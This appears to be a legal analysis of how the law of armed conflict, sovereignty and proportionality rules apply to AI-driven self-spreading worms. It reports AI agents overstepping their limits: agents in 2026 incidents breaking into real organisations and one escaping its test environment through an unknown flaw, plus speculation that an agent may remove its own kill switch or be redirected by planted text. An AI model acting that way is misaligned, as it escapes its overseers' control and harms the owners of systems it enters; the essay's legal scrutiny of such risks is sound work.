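A worm could also delete a country's pension records and leave every computer working. The law protects civilian objects, so whether it protects the records depends largely on whether data is an object. Most of the experts in the 2013 NATO CCDCOE manual thought data is not an object, because the ICRC's commentary describes an object as something visible and tangible. They accepted that an operation on data can be an attack if it stops a computer from working or causes physical harm. The minority objected that armies could then delete extremely valuable civilian datasets without breaking the rules on attacks, although the law is supposed to give civilians general protection from hostilities. The majority considered this an argument about what the law should be.

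Later proposals would protect only some data. Some experts at the workshop that Klonowska describes separated "content data", such as the material used to train an AI model, from "process data", such as the model itself. Others would protect only essential data. Klonowska's report calls this approach impractical, noting that it is difficult to say when data stops being essential. Under that test, an agent that enters thousands of machines would have to judge whether every database it found was essential.

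### Two states with the same malware

Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, of the Netherlands Defence Academy, show what follows from these disagreements in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025). In their example, states A and B are fighting the same enemy and send identical AI-driven malware into its systems. The malware finds targets, adapts to them and exploits them in near real time, without human intervention. Several of the enemy's military systems stop working. The effects spread to civilian systems, with severe consequences for the population, whose support for the war collapses.

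State A considers the release an attack, so it must comply with the detailed rules in Articles 51, 52 and 57(2) of Additional Protocol I. It must verify that the targets are military, take feasible precautions and weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. State B considers the same release, with the same effects on civilians, an ordinary military operation and does not regard itself as bound by those rules. It accepts only the general duty in Article 57(1) to take constant care to spare civilians, which applies to both states.

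Pouw and Pijpers think State B's position is arguably the more dangerous one. It may encourage states to design operations that stay just below the threshold of an attack, so that they get the greatest effect with the fewest legal duties. The disagreement is older than AI tools, but AI makes it matter more. A worm that disables many thousands of systems without breaking any component could do enormous harm and still fall outside the narrowest definition of attack.

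State B's argument is limited, though, because even states that require physical damage or injury may count indirect effects. Denmark, for example, includes substantial destruction that is a foreseeable secondary effect, and gives the example of disabling a military air traffic control system, which then leads to deaths. If State B could reasonably expect the loss of civilian systems to kill hospital patients, the operation was an attack even under State B's own definition. The two states' actual disagreement may therefore be about what was foreseeable, which is hard to determine for code that chooses its own route.

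### Force and intervention in peacetime

Pouw and Pijpers assume that the vast majority of offensive cyber operations take place outside armed conflict. Outside armed conflict, the rules that matter most between states are the ban on the use of force, the ban on intervention and, if it is a separate rule, the duty to respect sovereignty. These rules apply only to conduct that is legally attributable to a state.

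Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, argues that autonomy does little to change how the rules on sovereignty and intervention apply. People program an autonomous system and, more importantly, decide to use it, so a state cannot escape the rules by pointing out that nobody chose the particular target. Autonomy can make it harder to establish who did what and to predict what will happen, but these difficulties are factual rather than legal.

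Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another. The main exceptions are self-defence, authorisation by the Security Council and consent. Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, explains that many states decide whether a cyber operation is a use of force by asking whether its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of conventional force. An operation that causes serious physical damage, injury or death will usually qualify. An "armed attack" under the Charter is the gravest use of force and gives the victim a right of self-defence, whereas an "attack" under Additional Protocol I can be one small operation in a long war.

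The ban on the use of force does not depend on intent. Haataja imagines an "AI Stuxnet" that is given the goal of disrupting the Iranian centrifuges and left to work out how. If it behaved unpredictably and caused similar destruction in another country, the state that designed and activated it would have used force there too, even without intending to.

In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice described two elements of prohibited intervention. The operation must concern matters that a state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy, and it must use coercion. In Tallinn Manual 2.0, most of the experts defined coercion as an act designed to deprive a state of its freedom of choice. A minority thought it was enough for the act to take away the state's control over the matter in effect.

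Schmitt and Haataja both conclude that intervention requires an intention to coerce, so the rule is poorly suited to worms that cause unintended harm. Suppose a state releases a worm to spy on another government, and the worm unexpectedly paralyses the computers that count the votes in an election. The disruption may be as bad as sabotage, but the state did not intend to coerce the other, so there is no unlawful intervention. Schmitt gives a similar example in which a state steals vaccine research during a pandemic and the laboratories have to shut down to check their data. This delays the vaccine, though the state that stole the research did not intend it to.

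A state need not intend every technical detail of an operation for it to count as an intervention. If a state sends an AI version of Stuxnet to force Iran to stop enriching uranium, Haataja considers this an intervention even if the agent achieves it in a way its makers did not foresee. If the same worm also unintentionally stopped enrichment in a third country, it would not be an intervention there.

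### Is sovereignty a rule of its own?

Sovereignty could fill this gap, because a breach of it requires neither coercion nor intent. According to Schmitt, a state can violate another's sovereignty by causing sufficiently serious effects on the other's territory, whether on government or private computers, or by interfering with a function that belongs only to governments, such as collecting taxes or holding elections. The second kind of violation requires no damage, so the spying worm that paralysed the vote count would breach sovereignty. Wheatley (2023), in *Election hacking, the rule of sovereignty, and deductive reasoning*, notes that lawyers are said to prefer this rule because it avoids the problem of coercion.

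The UK government regards sovereignty as a fundamental principle but denies that it creates, by itself, a specific prohibition on cyber conduct beyond the ban on intervention. In 2020 Schmitt knew of no other state that had publicly taken this position, and in 2024 Haataja names only the UK as expressly holding it. The US Department of Defense leaned toward the same view in a 2017 memorandum, and its general counsel expressed some sympathy with it in 2020, but Haataja reports that the United States has since moved away from it.

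The British view is clearly a minority one among states that have stated a position. Haataja lists the Netherlands, France, Austria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Iran, New Zealand, Germany and Switzerland among those that disagree with it. CCDCOE quotes Finland as calling sovereignty "a primary rule of international law" whose breach is wrongful in itself. It also quotes Brazil as calling sovereignty a "standalone rule", one that covers states' use of information technology.

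States that accept the rule disagree about when an operation breaks it. An operation that causes more than trivial physical damage or injury does, and Schmitt thinks the prevailing view also counts permanent loss of function and damage that requires new parts. He mentions a 2012 operation against the oil company Saudi Aramco, which affected 35,000 computers and required replacing hard drives. There is no consensus on operations with lesser effects. France and Iran suggest that any unauthorised penetration of their systems is a breach, while New Zealand says that not every intrusion is.

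A worm released by a state could therefore have a different legal status in each country it reached. Suppose it copies itself onto a company's server in France, another in New Zealand and a third in Britain, and does nothing else. France would consider the copy on its territory a breach of sovereignty, and New Zealand probably would not. Britain would not either, because it does not recognise sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can breach. An adaptive worm could reach all three countries in an afternoon without the people who launched it knowing in advance that it would.

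### Who bears the risk of a mistake?

A state whose worm spreads beyond its target might plead an honest and reasonable mistake. Schmitt considers a state that responds to another's unlawful operation with an autonomous tool. The tool then spills over and permanently disables systems in an uninvolved third state, which the responding state had good reason to believe would not happen. Schmitt accepts that the law is unsettled but thinks the mistake should not excuse the breach, because otherwise the third state would have no claim to reparation and would bear the loss from another state's error. He argues that the less control a state keeps over an operation, the more sensible it is for that state to carry the risk.

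Tallinn Manual 2.0 takes the view that a reasonable mistake can excuse force used in self-defence, because failing to respond to an armed attack can have extremely serious consequences. Some of its experts wanted to extend this to countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law, but most held that a state taking countermeasures does so at its own risk.

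A plea of necessity may offer more help to a state whose defensive tool spreads to other countries. It can excuse harm even to an innocent state if the operation was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and did not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. It would rarely cover an adaptive worm released for ordinary advantage. Schmitt's allocation of risk seems right for such a worm, because the releasing state chose a tool whose path it cannot predict and the countries on that path had no part in the decision.

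### Which law covers each kind of release?

A **state release** can fall under either body of law. A military unit that sends a worm through an enemy's fuel depots during a war easily meets the first two tests. If the unit expects the worm to start fires, distinction and proportionality apply. If it expects only that the enemy will have to reinstall software, France holds that these rules still apply, while Israel holds that they do not. If copies reach a country outside the war, that country is protected by the rules on force and sovereignty and by the law of neutrality. In peacetime, the same unit would have to comply with the rules on force and intervention and, in most states' view, the rules on sovereignty. A peacetime release that caused serious enough damage could itself begin an armed conflict.

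Most malicious private releases fall outside both the law of armed conflict and the rule on sovereignty. A gang that encrypts clinics' data for ransom is not a party to an armed conflict, even if patients die. It also cannot breach a state's sovereignty in the legal sense, because it is not itself a state. Schmitt says the same of patriotic hackers and cyber criminals who act without a state's backing. This changes if a state directs the gang, or if the gang's members take part in an existing war.

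An **unordered release** by a company's agent normally falls outside both the law of armed conflict and the rules on force, intervention and sovereignty. Neither applied to the 2026 intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, even when an American company's agent reached non-public Australian government information, because the intrusions had no known link to an armed conflict and, as far as is known, no state was behind them. If an intelligence agency's agent had done the same without orders, the lack of an order would have ruled out intervention, but Australia could still have asked whether its sovereignty had been violated. For a company's agent, the remaining questions are whether the state where the company operates had a duty of due diligence to prevent the harm, and what the company is liable for under national law.

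## When is self-spreading code an indiscriminate weapon?

A state at war may not use a weapon that it cannot aim, or one whose effects it cannot limit. Such a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, and the ban applies however carefully a commander picks the moment to use it. Biological weapons are the standard example, since nobody can choose whom an epidemic infects. Worms raise a similar worry because soldiers and civilians share networks, and an adaptive worm also determines its own route through them. But the ban concerns harm rather than spreading itself, and it covers only attacks in an armed conflict, so in practice it matters mostly for releases by states.

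### What the treaty and the Tallinn rule prohibit

Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks and defines three kinds:

- (a) the attacker does not direct the attack at a specific military objective;
- (b) the attacker uses a method or means of combat that nobody could direct at one;
- (c) the attacker uses a method or means whose effects nobody could limit as the law requires.

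In each case, this must make it the kind of attack that hits military objectives and civilians alike. The ICRC's *Rule 12* treats the same definition as customary law in both international and non-international conflicts. On that view, the definition also binds states that have not joined the Protocol, such as the United States.

Point (a) concerns the attacker's conduct. A gunner who fires an accurate gun into a town without picking a target violates point (a). Points (b) and (c) concern the weapon, and the Tallinn experts covered them in a separate rule, Rule 43 in NATO CCDCOE's 2013 manual and Rule 105 in the 2017 edition. Schmitt explains in the introduction to the 2017 edition that it replaced the first and renumbered all the rules. Under this rule, a means or method of cyber warfare is indiscriminate by nature if its user cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit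 its effects as the law of armed conflict requires.

The rule has the same wording in both editions. CCDCOE's *Scenario 10*, a worked example about self-copying malware, quotes two key passages of the 2017 commentary, and both match the 2013 text.

### How the experts read it

The experts read the aiming requirement narrowly, as excluding only weapons that are essentially "shots in the dark", where nobody can predict whether the code will hit a specific military objective or a legally protected computer. A worm that wipes the first thousand machines it reaches on the public internet would fail this test. The requirement would still allow an imprecise worm that usually finds the right military server but occasionally damages a civilian one, though its user would also have to comply with the rules on precautions and proportionality.

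The effects requirement covers weapons that their user can aim but cannot contain. In the experts' example, a state has malware that can target particular military networks but, once inside, will inevitably spread into civilian networks and cause harm there. Because the state cannot control this spread, the malware is unlawful even though it hits its military target first.

Self-spreading code is indiscriminate only if its uncontrolled effects cause harm serious enough to count as collateral damage. The experts therefore disregarded the uncontrolled spread of effects that are harmless or merely annoying. They concluded that malware like Stuxnet, which spreads widely through civilian systems but damages only specific enemy equipment, does not break the rule.

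At least two governments have taken similar positions. Germany regards viruses designed to spread harmful effects uncontrollably as unlawful, but accepts malware that spreads widely through civilian systems and damages only a specific military target. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Chapter XVI Cyber Operations* (2015) gives a virus programmed to "spread and destroy uncontrollably within civilian internet systems" as an example of an inherently indiscriminate weapon. It also quotes a US submission to a UN group of experts that goes slightly further, describing cyber tools as potentially indiscriminate if nobody can predict *or* control their effects. Including prediction could matter for an adaptive worm, which might be unpredictable even if its user could stop it.

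The experts also excused some accidents. If a weapon has passed a proper legal review, its user does not break the rule when an unforeseeable malfunction or reconfiguration of a system makes the weapon's effects indiscriminate in a particular attack.

The experts admitted that they had struggled to think of any cyber weapon that would break the rule. They reasoned that even code that cannot distinguish between targets could lawfully be used in a closed military network, where it would be unlikely to reach anything the law protects. They still kept the rule because the technology was advancing quickly.

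Taken literally, the closed-network example could excuse almost any self-spreading code. The commentary applies the effects requirement only to weapons whose effects nobody could limit "in any circumstances", and one can nearly always imagine a sealed network somewhere. This may be why the experts found it so hard to name an example. Judging a weapon by its normal use avoids this problem. CCDCOE does this in its worked example, where the state must assess what the malware would do if used as the state expects to use it. A state that builds a worm for the open internet therefore cannot defend it by pointing out that it would do no harm in a sealed network.

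### A bad weapon or a bad use of one

A lawful weapon can still be used unlawfully. Suppose a military unit builds a worm to disable every machine on an isolated radar network. The worm cannot tell military machines from civilian ones, but it is not indiscriminate by nature, because the network where it is normally meant to be used has no civilian machines. If an officer releases it on the public internet, that release is an indiscriminate attack. The state may still keep the worm after this misuse, whereas it may never use a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature.

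An attack can also be indiscriminate even if the code never spreads beyond its target. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 22*, one state puts malware directly into its enemy's air-defence missiles, and the malware spreads no further. Some missiles explode on their launchpads, which is a lawful attack on a military objective. Others take off, fly out of control and hit towns. The analysis treats this part of the operation as indiscriminate because the strikes on towns were a foreseeable result of interfering with the missiles' control systems.

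Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano (2021), in *Limiting Viral Spread*, think it makes little sense to distinguish between automated malware that is indiscriminate by nature and automated malware that is used indiscriminately, because its design settles in advance how it will act on each machine. They would therefore judge the design, above all whether the code checks what kind of system it has entered before it does damage. Stuxnet made this check, while NotPetya, a destructive worm of 2017, did not. They propose this test as a voluntary norm for operations below the level of force, where the law on indiscriminate attacks does not apply.

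For a worm with fixed instructions this is largely right, although the choice of where to release it still matters, as the radar example shows. It works less well for an adaptive worm, because the same model and scaffolding might map a network without harming it under one prompt and destroy it under another. The answer then depends less on the design and more on the instructions and the starting point. To decide whether an adaptive worm is indiscriminate by nature, a lawyer would have to examine the whole system, including the prompt and the type of network it is meant for. An open-weight model built for general use is not a weapon just because somebody could make it part of one.

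### Is code ever a weapon?

Biller and Schmitt (2019), in *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations as Weapons, Means, or Methods*, argue that code is never a weapon or a means of warfare. They compare accepted weapons (clubs, bullets, explosives, fire, Tasers, lasers, radiation, chemicals and germs) and conclude that a weapon is designed to injure or damage directly, with no further device or action in between. They call this a *terminal effect*. When a mobile phone sets off a bomb, the bomb has a terminal effect and the phone does not. They reject energy transfer as the defining feature because germs transfer none, and immediate harm because radiation may take years to make someone ill.

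Biller and Schmitt argue that code is never a weapon because it does not cause damage directly. Code is a message containing instructions that the receiving computer carries out. Stuxnet sent instructions to a control system, which then spun the centrifuges too fast. Biller and Schmitt compare this with an air traffic controller who tells a pilot in bad weather that the plane is at 2,000 feet when it is at 500. The controller is responsible for the crash, but nobody would call the message a weapon. They reject the analogy with a biological virus because a virus damages cells itself, without the body having to act on an instruction.

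Biller and Schmitt acknowledge that most scholars lean the other way. Boothby (2013), in *Methods and Means of Cyber Warfare*, treats the ultimate effects as the critical factor. The Tallinn experts likewise count software as a means of warfare if someone designs, uses or intends to use it for a cyber attack. CCDCOE calls Biller and Schmitt's approach "novel". In the same worked example, one state uses a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to overwhelm another's emergency services. CCDCOE treats the botnet as a weapon in the ordinary sense because one side commands it to cause harm.

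The comparison with the pilot is also weaker than it looks, because a pilot can doubt, check or ignore a message, while a computer that accepts a malicious command executes it. This makes the command seem more like a trigger than a lie. Some state practice does support Biller and Schmitt, since the US Air Force and the British Ministry of Defence speak of cyber "capabilities" and seem reluctant to call them weapons.

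Whether code is a means of warfare matters less when the code is indiscriminate, because Article 51(4) and Rule 105 also cover methods of warfare, and Biller and Schmitt agree that cyber operations can be methods. They also accept that any operation amounting to an attack must comply with all the rules on targeting, so a worm used in an attack must comply even if it is classed as a message.

Biller and Schmitt understand methods as categories of operation rather than individual programs, which changes what lawyers have to judge. The category "releasing code that copies itself" can hardly be indiscriminate by nature, because some worms damage only their targets. If Biller and Schmitt are right, lawyers would have to treat most bad worms as indiscriminate uses of a permissible method and judge each release separately. The usual view lets lawyers condemn a particular worm before anyone releases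 it, which is a considerable advantage when the code may be impossible to recall.

### Does reasoning make a worm easier to aim?

In one respect, an adaptive worm should be easier to aim than any earlier worm. Stuxnet recognised its target by checking for a particular type of controller and equipment running within a particular frequency range. Its makers could write that check only because they already knew in detail what was inside the plant. An AI agent can work from a description of its target. It could read the documents, user names and software on a machine nobody had seen before and infer that the machine belongs to a fuel depot's control room, or recognise that it belongs to a clinic and leave.

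A state would have to build and test a worm's ability to limit itself to chosen targets. Guan and colleagues' worm was built to do the opposite and take over every machine it could. A worm built that way and instructed to destroy whatever it enters would be indiscriminate on any network that civilians share.

A worm that spreads everywhere but damages only the machines it classifies as military is a harder case, because whether it is indiscriminate depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose it reaches 10,000 civilian computers and 50 military ones. It correctly identifies all 50 military computers but misclassifies 1% of the civilian ones as military. It then damages 50 military computers and 100 civilian ones, so two-thirds of the computers it damages are civilian even though it classifies about 99% of them all correctly.

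The experts gave no acceptable error rate, and it is unclear whether they would have called this worm imprecise or blind. The risk to any one civilian computer is small, but most of the computers the worm hits are not the enemy's. This was much less of a problem with Stuxnet because very few machines in the world could match its check by accident. CCDCOE's checklist for self-copying malware accordingly includes the probability that the code will find its target device in a non-military system.

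The simplest remedy is to restrict where the worm can spread. With the same error rate, a worm that reaches only 100 civilian machines would damage one. The law does not forbid harmless spreading, but a state that relies on an AI model's judgement therefore has a good reason to limit the worm's spread.

Someone may also deliberately mislead the model. Decoys and other ruses are lawful in war, so a state has to expect its enemy to disguise military machines as something else. Experiments with worms that travel between AI assistants have shown that a model may follow a stranger's instructions as if they came from its owner. A line of text on an enemy server might therefore redirect an adaptive worm, but not one with a fixed check, which would not read the text. A model that identifies targets by reasoning can also make a mistake by reasoning correctly from a false premise. When Anthropic's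 models broke into real organisations in 2026, they had been told that everything around them was simulated.

A worm that reasons can aim at targets that nobody could have specified in a traditional worm's code, but its aim is less reliable. The aiming requirement does not rule out every adaptive worm. A state that wanted to use one would need evidence of how often it misidentifies machines on networks like the one it would attack, including when the enemy is trying to deceive it.

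### What could limit the damage?

A lawyer reviewing a traditional worm can ask an engineer to separate the code that spreads from the code that does damage. The malware in CCDCOE's Scenario 10 copies itself through civilian networks and looks for a controller that several states use to maintain military equipment. If it finds one, it alters the maintenance process so that the equipment breaks. Otherwise, it tries to spread further and shuts itself down on that machine. Engineers can inspect the condition that triggers the damage, and tests show that civilian machines only slow down briefly. The malware meets the effects requirement as long as its effects on civilian machines remain that limited.

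An adaptive worm has no clean division between spreading and doing damage. The model writes its attack as it goes along, so an attempt to spread may itself do damage. Guan and colleagues' worm often wrote faulty attack code, which can crash the target service. An agent might also restart a server, delete files to free up space for its model, or switch off a program in its way. A fixed check on the final, destructive step would not prevent any of this.

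CCDCOE considers that an effective kill switch strengthens the case that malware is not indiscriminate by nature, since it lets the attacker stop the spread if something unexpected happens. But an agent that can rewrite its own code may remove the switch. A state would have more dependable control if it kept the model on its own servers and had every copy of the worm query it there. Shutting down those servers would leave the copies unable to adapt, and could stop them altogether if they contained no other attack code. The military drawback is that the enemy could also disable the worm by cutting the connection. A worm that runs an open-weight model on infected machines doesn't depend on that connection, which makes it more robust but leaves its user much less able to limit what it does.

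Confining code to a closed military network is also a less certain answer than it was in 2013. The experts were thinking of code that could not get out, but an agent may look for a way out, as OpenAI's agents did when they left their test environment through a previously unknown flaw. For this purpose, a network is closed only if it can contain something that is actively searching for an exit. Isolation can also fail without any AI. Kaminska and colleagues report that the first version of Stuxnet got into an isolated Iranian plant on a USB drive.

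An adaptive worm with destructive instructions, released on an open network and running its model on the machines it infects, is probably the closest thing yet to the example the experts could not find. A state might point to the word "inevitably" in the experts' illustration and argue that harmful spread was only a risk, since nobody has shown how far such a worm would get against well-defended networks. This defence is not very convincing, because the experts also described the core of the prohibition as covering effects that nobody can control and that therefore *can* spread into civilian networks. Under that wording, the attacker's lack of control matters more than how far the worm spreads.

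A worm's ability to adapt does not by itself make it an indiscriminate weapon. An adaptive worm would not be indiscriminate if, for example, a state kept the model on its own servers, confined the worm to a military network that it had tested for routes out, and had the worm do nothing more harmful than collect information.

### Is taking over a computer already harm?

An adaptive worm needs computing power, which it may take from civilians. A foreign army's worm might use a university's server for weeks to plan break-ins to other computers, without damaging the server or deleting any files.

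Under the Tallinn commentary, a brief slowdown like the one in CCDCOE's example is probably not harm of the relevant kind. CCDCOE puts the limit at effects that exceed mere inconvenience or annoyance, and such a slowdown may not exceed it. The US Department of Defense also excludes minor, brief interruptions of civilian internet service from the proportionality assessment, along with the resulting economic losses in the enemy state, such as those of businesses that cannot trade online.

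Running a large AI model puts a substantial, prolonged load on a server, and whether that counts as damage may depend on whose definition applies. Kaminska and colleagues report that France counts an operation as causing damage if it stops a system from providing its service, even temporarily and reversibly. A server so busy with the worm's queries that it can no longer do its own work would meet that definition. Israel, which requires physical damage, would presumably disagree. What the server was being used for matters too. If it helped doctors read scans and the delay foreseeably killed a patient, the harm would count on any view.

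Even if the takeover does not count as harm under Rule 105, legal limits still apply. According to the US Department of Defense, an operation that seizes enemy property without amounting to an attack must be "imperatively demanded by the necessities of war". The department also holds that operations below the level of an attack should not cause unnecessary inconvenience to civilians or neutrals. It is arguable whether borrowing a processor counts as seizing it, but if a worm takes over every civilian GPU it can find, whoever released it would have difficulty showing that each one was needed.

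For the owner of an infected server, the greater danger may be an enemy attack on it. The Tallinn experts count a botnet as a means of warfare but not the internet in general, because an attacker must control an object for it to qualify. By the same reasoning, a university server that runs a worm's model becomes part of the weapon. Civilian objects can become military objectives through their use, so the other side might lawfully attack the server if its destruction offered a definite military advantage. The harm requirement in Rule 105 does not obviously account for a worm that exposes the university's property to attack without itself damaging it.

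A worm can also spread through neutral countries. The US Department of Defense accepts that a state at war may send data through a neutral country's public networks, even data that amounts to a cyber weapon. Biller and Schmitt agree, because they regard code as a communication. But a state at war may not use neutral territory as a base of operations. A worm that installs its model on a server in a neutral country and plans its next break-ins there is no longer comparable to a telegraph message passing through.

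### Can a state still plead a malfunction?

The experts' excuse for unforeseeable malfunctions assumes that something has gone wrong with a system. An adaptive worm that finds an unexpected way into a civilian network has not malfunctioned, because it was built to find unexpected ways in. The excuse would better fit a case in which, for instance, the enemy connected a hospital to a previously isolated military network an hour before the release and the attacker had no means of learning about it.

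Some failures will be real malfunctions, such as a worm that fails to stop when instructed. Whether these are foreseeable depends on how specifically they are described. OpenAI could not have named in advance the flaw that its agents used in July 2026, but after that incident any informed government would know that an agent might leave a closed network. CCDCOE's missile example supports using the broader description. The attackers could foresee that missiles with damaged controls would go astray, and it did not matter that they could not predict which towns the missiles would hit.

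States could object that if one agent's escape makes every later escape foreseeable, they could never plead that a failure was unforeseeable, and any failure of an AI weapon would count against its user. They could add that the 2026 incidents involved models with safeguards switched off, and that an army would build its tools more carefully. These objections have some merit. CCDCOE bases the assessment of a weapon on the reasonable expectations of the state deploying it, and what a state can reasonably expect depends on what it has done to find out. A state could still argue that a new kind of failure was unforeseeable if it had tested its worm against realistic networks, with the model free to look for exits, but not if it had tested only whether the worm worked.

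Government warnings also make it harder to claim that the effects were unforeseen. Kaminska and colleagues cite a Dutch warning to a UN working group that whoever launches a self-directing cyber operation no longer controls it, and so cannot guarantee that it stays within international law. They go further than the Tallinn experts and propose a norm that doesn't allow this excuse at all. Coding errors and unforeseen interactions between systems would breach it just as deliberate recklessness would.

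The ban on indiscriminate weapons is hard to apply when an army's own agent releases code without orders. Suppose a military unit deploys an agent to monitor enemy networks, and the agent spreads code that damages civilian computers. The Tallinn experts define a cyber weapon by whether its design, use or intended use makes it capable of causing injury or damage. Nobody designed or intended the monitoring agent for that, so the unit's lawyers may never have reviewed it as a weapon. The ban might then not apply, but the army also couldn't use the excuse for malfunctions, which covers only weapons that have passed a review. The army would still have a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians, and the question would be whether it took enough care when it gave the agent network access.

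## How can an attacker judge proportionality when the code picks its own targets?

Even if a worm is not indiscriminate by nature, each attack with it must pass the proportionality test in Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, which requires that the expected civilian harm not be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. An attacker can at least look at what stands near a target before firing a missile, but whoever releases an adaptive worm has to weigh harm against advantage without knowing which machines it will enter.

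### What does the test compare?

Under the *Tallinn Manual* (NATO CCDCOE, 2013), attackers must judge proportionality by the information reasonably available to them when they plan, approve or carry out the attack, and nobody may judge them with hindsight. In the *Galić* case, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected.

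Civilian harm includes deaths, injuries and damage to objects, and in some circumstances loss of function, but not inconvenience, stress or fear. It also includes foreseeable knock-on effects. An attacker who disrupts satellite navigation, for example, must count the ship and aircraft accidents likely to result. An attacker whose malware will probably spread from a military system to a few civilian ones must count the damage there too, but not the damage caused if somebody unforeseeably carries the malware into a civilian system on a portable drive.

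The military advantage must be real and fairly close in time, but the attacker may consider the attack as a whole, so a worm that blinds a radar during an air raid counts as part of the raid. International law does not define "excessive". Most of the experts thought that even extensive civilian damage could be lawful if the advantage was great enough, and that slight damage could be unlawful if the advantage was negligible.

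### Why does uncertainty about spread matter so much?

Consider an illustrative example with invented numbers. An army releases a worm on one enemy computer, and every other computer it reaches is civilian. Each infected computer infects R others and then breaks down for good. After seven generations, which was the longest chain in Guan and colleagues' experiments, the total number of infected computers is:

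1 + R + R² + … + R⁷ = (R⁸ − 1) / (R − 1)

If R is 0.8, each generation is smaller than the last and the total is about 4. If R is 2, the total is 255. If the army's engineers consider the two values equally likely, the expected total is halfway between 4 and 255, or about 130. An engineer who averages the two values of R first and puts 1.4 into the formula gets only about 34.

The shortcut fails because the total rises much faster than R does. Nearly all the expected damage comes from the case in which the worm spreads well, and averaging R hides that case. The gap widens with every generation:

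| | 3 generations | 7 generations | 14 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0.8 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| R = 1.4 | 7 | 34 | 386 |
| R = 2 | 15 | 255 | 32,767 |
| Expected total if 0.8 and 2 are equally likely | 9 | 130 | 16,386 |

In a real outbreak, R differs from machine to machine and falls as the worm runs out of new ones to infect, so no value of R could have produced 255 infections on Guan and colleagues' network of 33 machines. The open internet does not limit a worm to so few infections. An army might know exactly what its worm does to each computer and still be wrong about the total harm by a factor of 60, because it does not know whether R is above or below 1. The number of infected machines is also only a rough guide to harm, since one computer in an intensive care unit may matter more than 200 in offices.

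### How should an attacker count harm that may not happen?

The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether an attacker may discount civilian harm by its probability. A minority would allow this, so that less likely harm would need less military advantage to justify it. The majority rejected any discount. They would count harm in full if the attacker reasonably expects it and exclude harm that is merely speculative.

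The two approaches give very different results for a worm. In the example, a 50% chance is hard to call speculative, so the army would probably count all 255 computers under the majority's approach and about 130, the expected total, under the minority's. If the engineers instead put the chance that R is 2 at only 5%, the expected total is about 17, but under the majority's approach the army might dismiss the large outbreak as speculative and count only 4.

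The majority's approach is stricter about likely outbreaks and more lenient about unlikely ones. That leniency is a serious weakness for self-propagating code, because an unlikely outbreak can account for most of the expected harm. The minority's approach handles unlikely outbreaks better, but it depends on probabilities that a state may have no good way to estimate. The experts said that harm need not be certain for an attacker to "expect" it and that a mere possibility is not enough, but they did not say how likely it must be.

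### What must an attacker do to spare civilians?

Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions even if the civilian harm they expect would not be excessive. They must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military, and choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones.

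Verification is the hardest of these duties to meet with an adaptive worm. The Tallinn experts accept that an attacker may be unable to map a network beforehand without revealing the operation. But an attacker who lacks reliable information must limit the attack to the parts it can verify, or call it off. If nobody has mapped the network, the attacker must either confine the worm's damage to machines that people have already checked or rely on the model to check each new one.

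When choosing means, attackers must consider physical weapons as well as code, but they need not accept an option that would bring them less military advantage. Even if an attack would be proportionate, the attacker may not treat a mainly civilian data centre as one target when it could feasibly disable the two military servers inside individually. A state that knows where those servers are would find it hard to justify sending a destructive worm through the centre to find them.

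The duty to cancel an attack includes a duty to monitor it for as long as that is feasible. In the experts' example, one state has hidden code in another's military network, and the code detects that the enemy has recently connected its emergency services to the same network. The attacker must suspend the operation until it has found out how it would affect those services. A worm that is out of contact cannot alert the attacker to such a change. The experts say that attacks that are hard to monitor need closer scrutiny during planning.

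### When must somebody make the judgement?

Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, argues that the timing of precautions should be more flexible in cyber operations than in physical ones. The article is mainly about a state that has to respond to an incursion within seconds, with no time to study the enemy's network. Such a state should take some precautions before the incursion and others after its response.

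Margulies groups these precautions under four headings. *Reconnaissance* means mapping a likely adversary's network in advance, which Margulies considers a duty wherever feasible, even if it requires espionage. *Coordination* means using more than one algorithm or sensor, often with one system monitoring another. *Repair* means helping to fix unintended damage, for example by supplying a patch. *Review* means regularly examining how the agents have performed in the field.

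Requiring two models to agree that a machine is military before the worm damages it could reduce the identification errors discussed in the previous section. If each model mistakes 1% of civilian machines for military ones, and their mistakes are independent, both would misidentify only one civilian machine in 10,000. Their mistakes may not be independent, though, if the same misleading file fools both.

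Margulies would let repair by a patch reduce the harm that counts towards proportionality in war, but acknowledges that repair is the least practicable of the four and the furthest from existing law. The enemy is unlikely to install software from its attacker, so Margulies suggests that a neutral organisation might pass patches on. Even then, a patch may not stop an adaptive worm, which does not depend on any single flaw. Proportionality is judged by what the attacker expected beforehand, so an attacker should count only the repairs it can realistically expect to happen.

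A judgement made early can also go out of date, as it did when the enemy in the Tallinn example connected its emergency services. The attacker has decided that the harm is acceptable if the network still looks as it did when somebody mapped it, and someone or something has to check this later. Preparing early makes sense for a defence that has to act within seconds, but an adaptive worm may take days to spread, so speed is a poor reason to leave people out once it is running.

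### Can code take precautions?

Eric Talbot Jensen, a member of both Tallinn expert groups, argues that Article 57 does not require human judgement in targeting decisions. In a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), he reads the article as requiring an analysis, which machines may one day do as well as people or better. He therefore argues that the test should be whether the attack complies with the law, regardless of whether a person or a machine ensured that it did.

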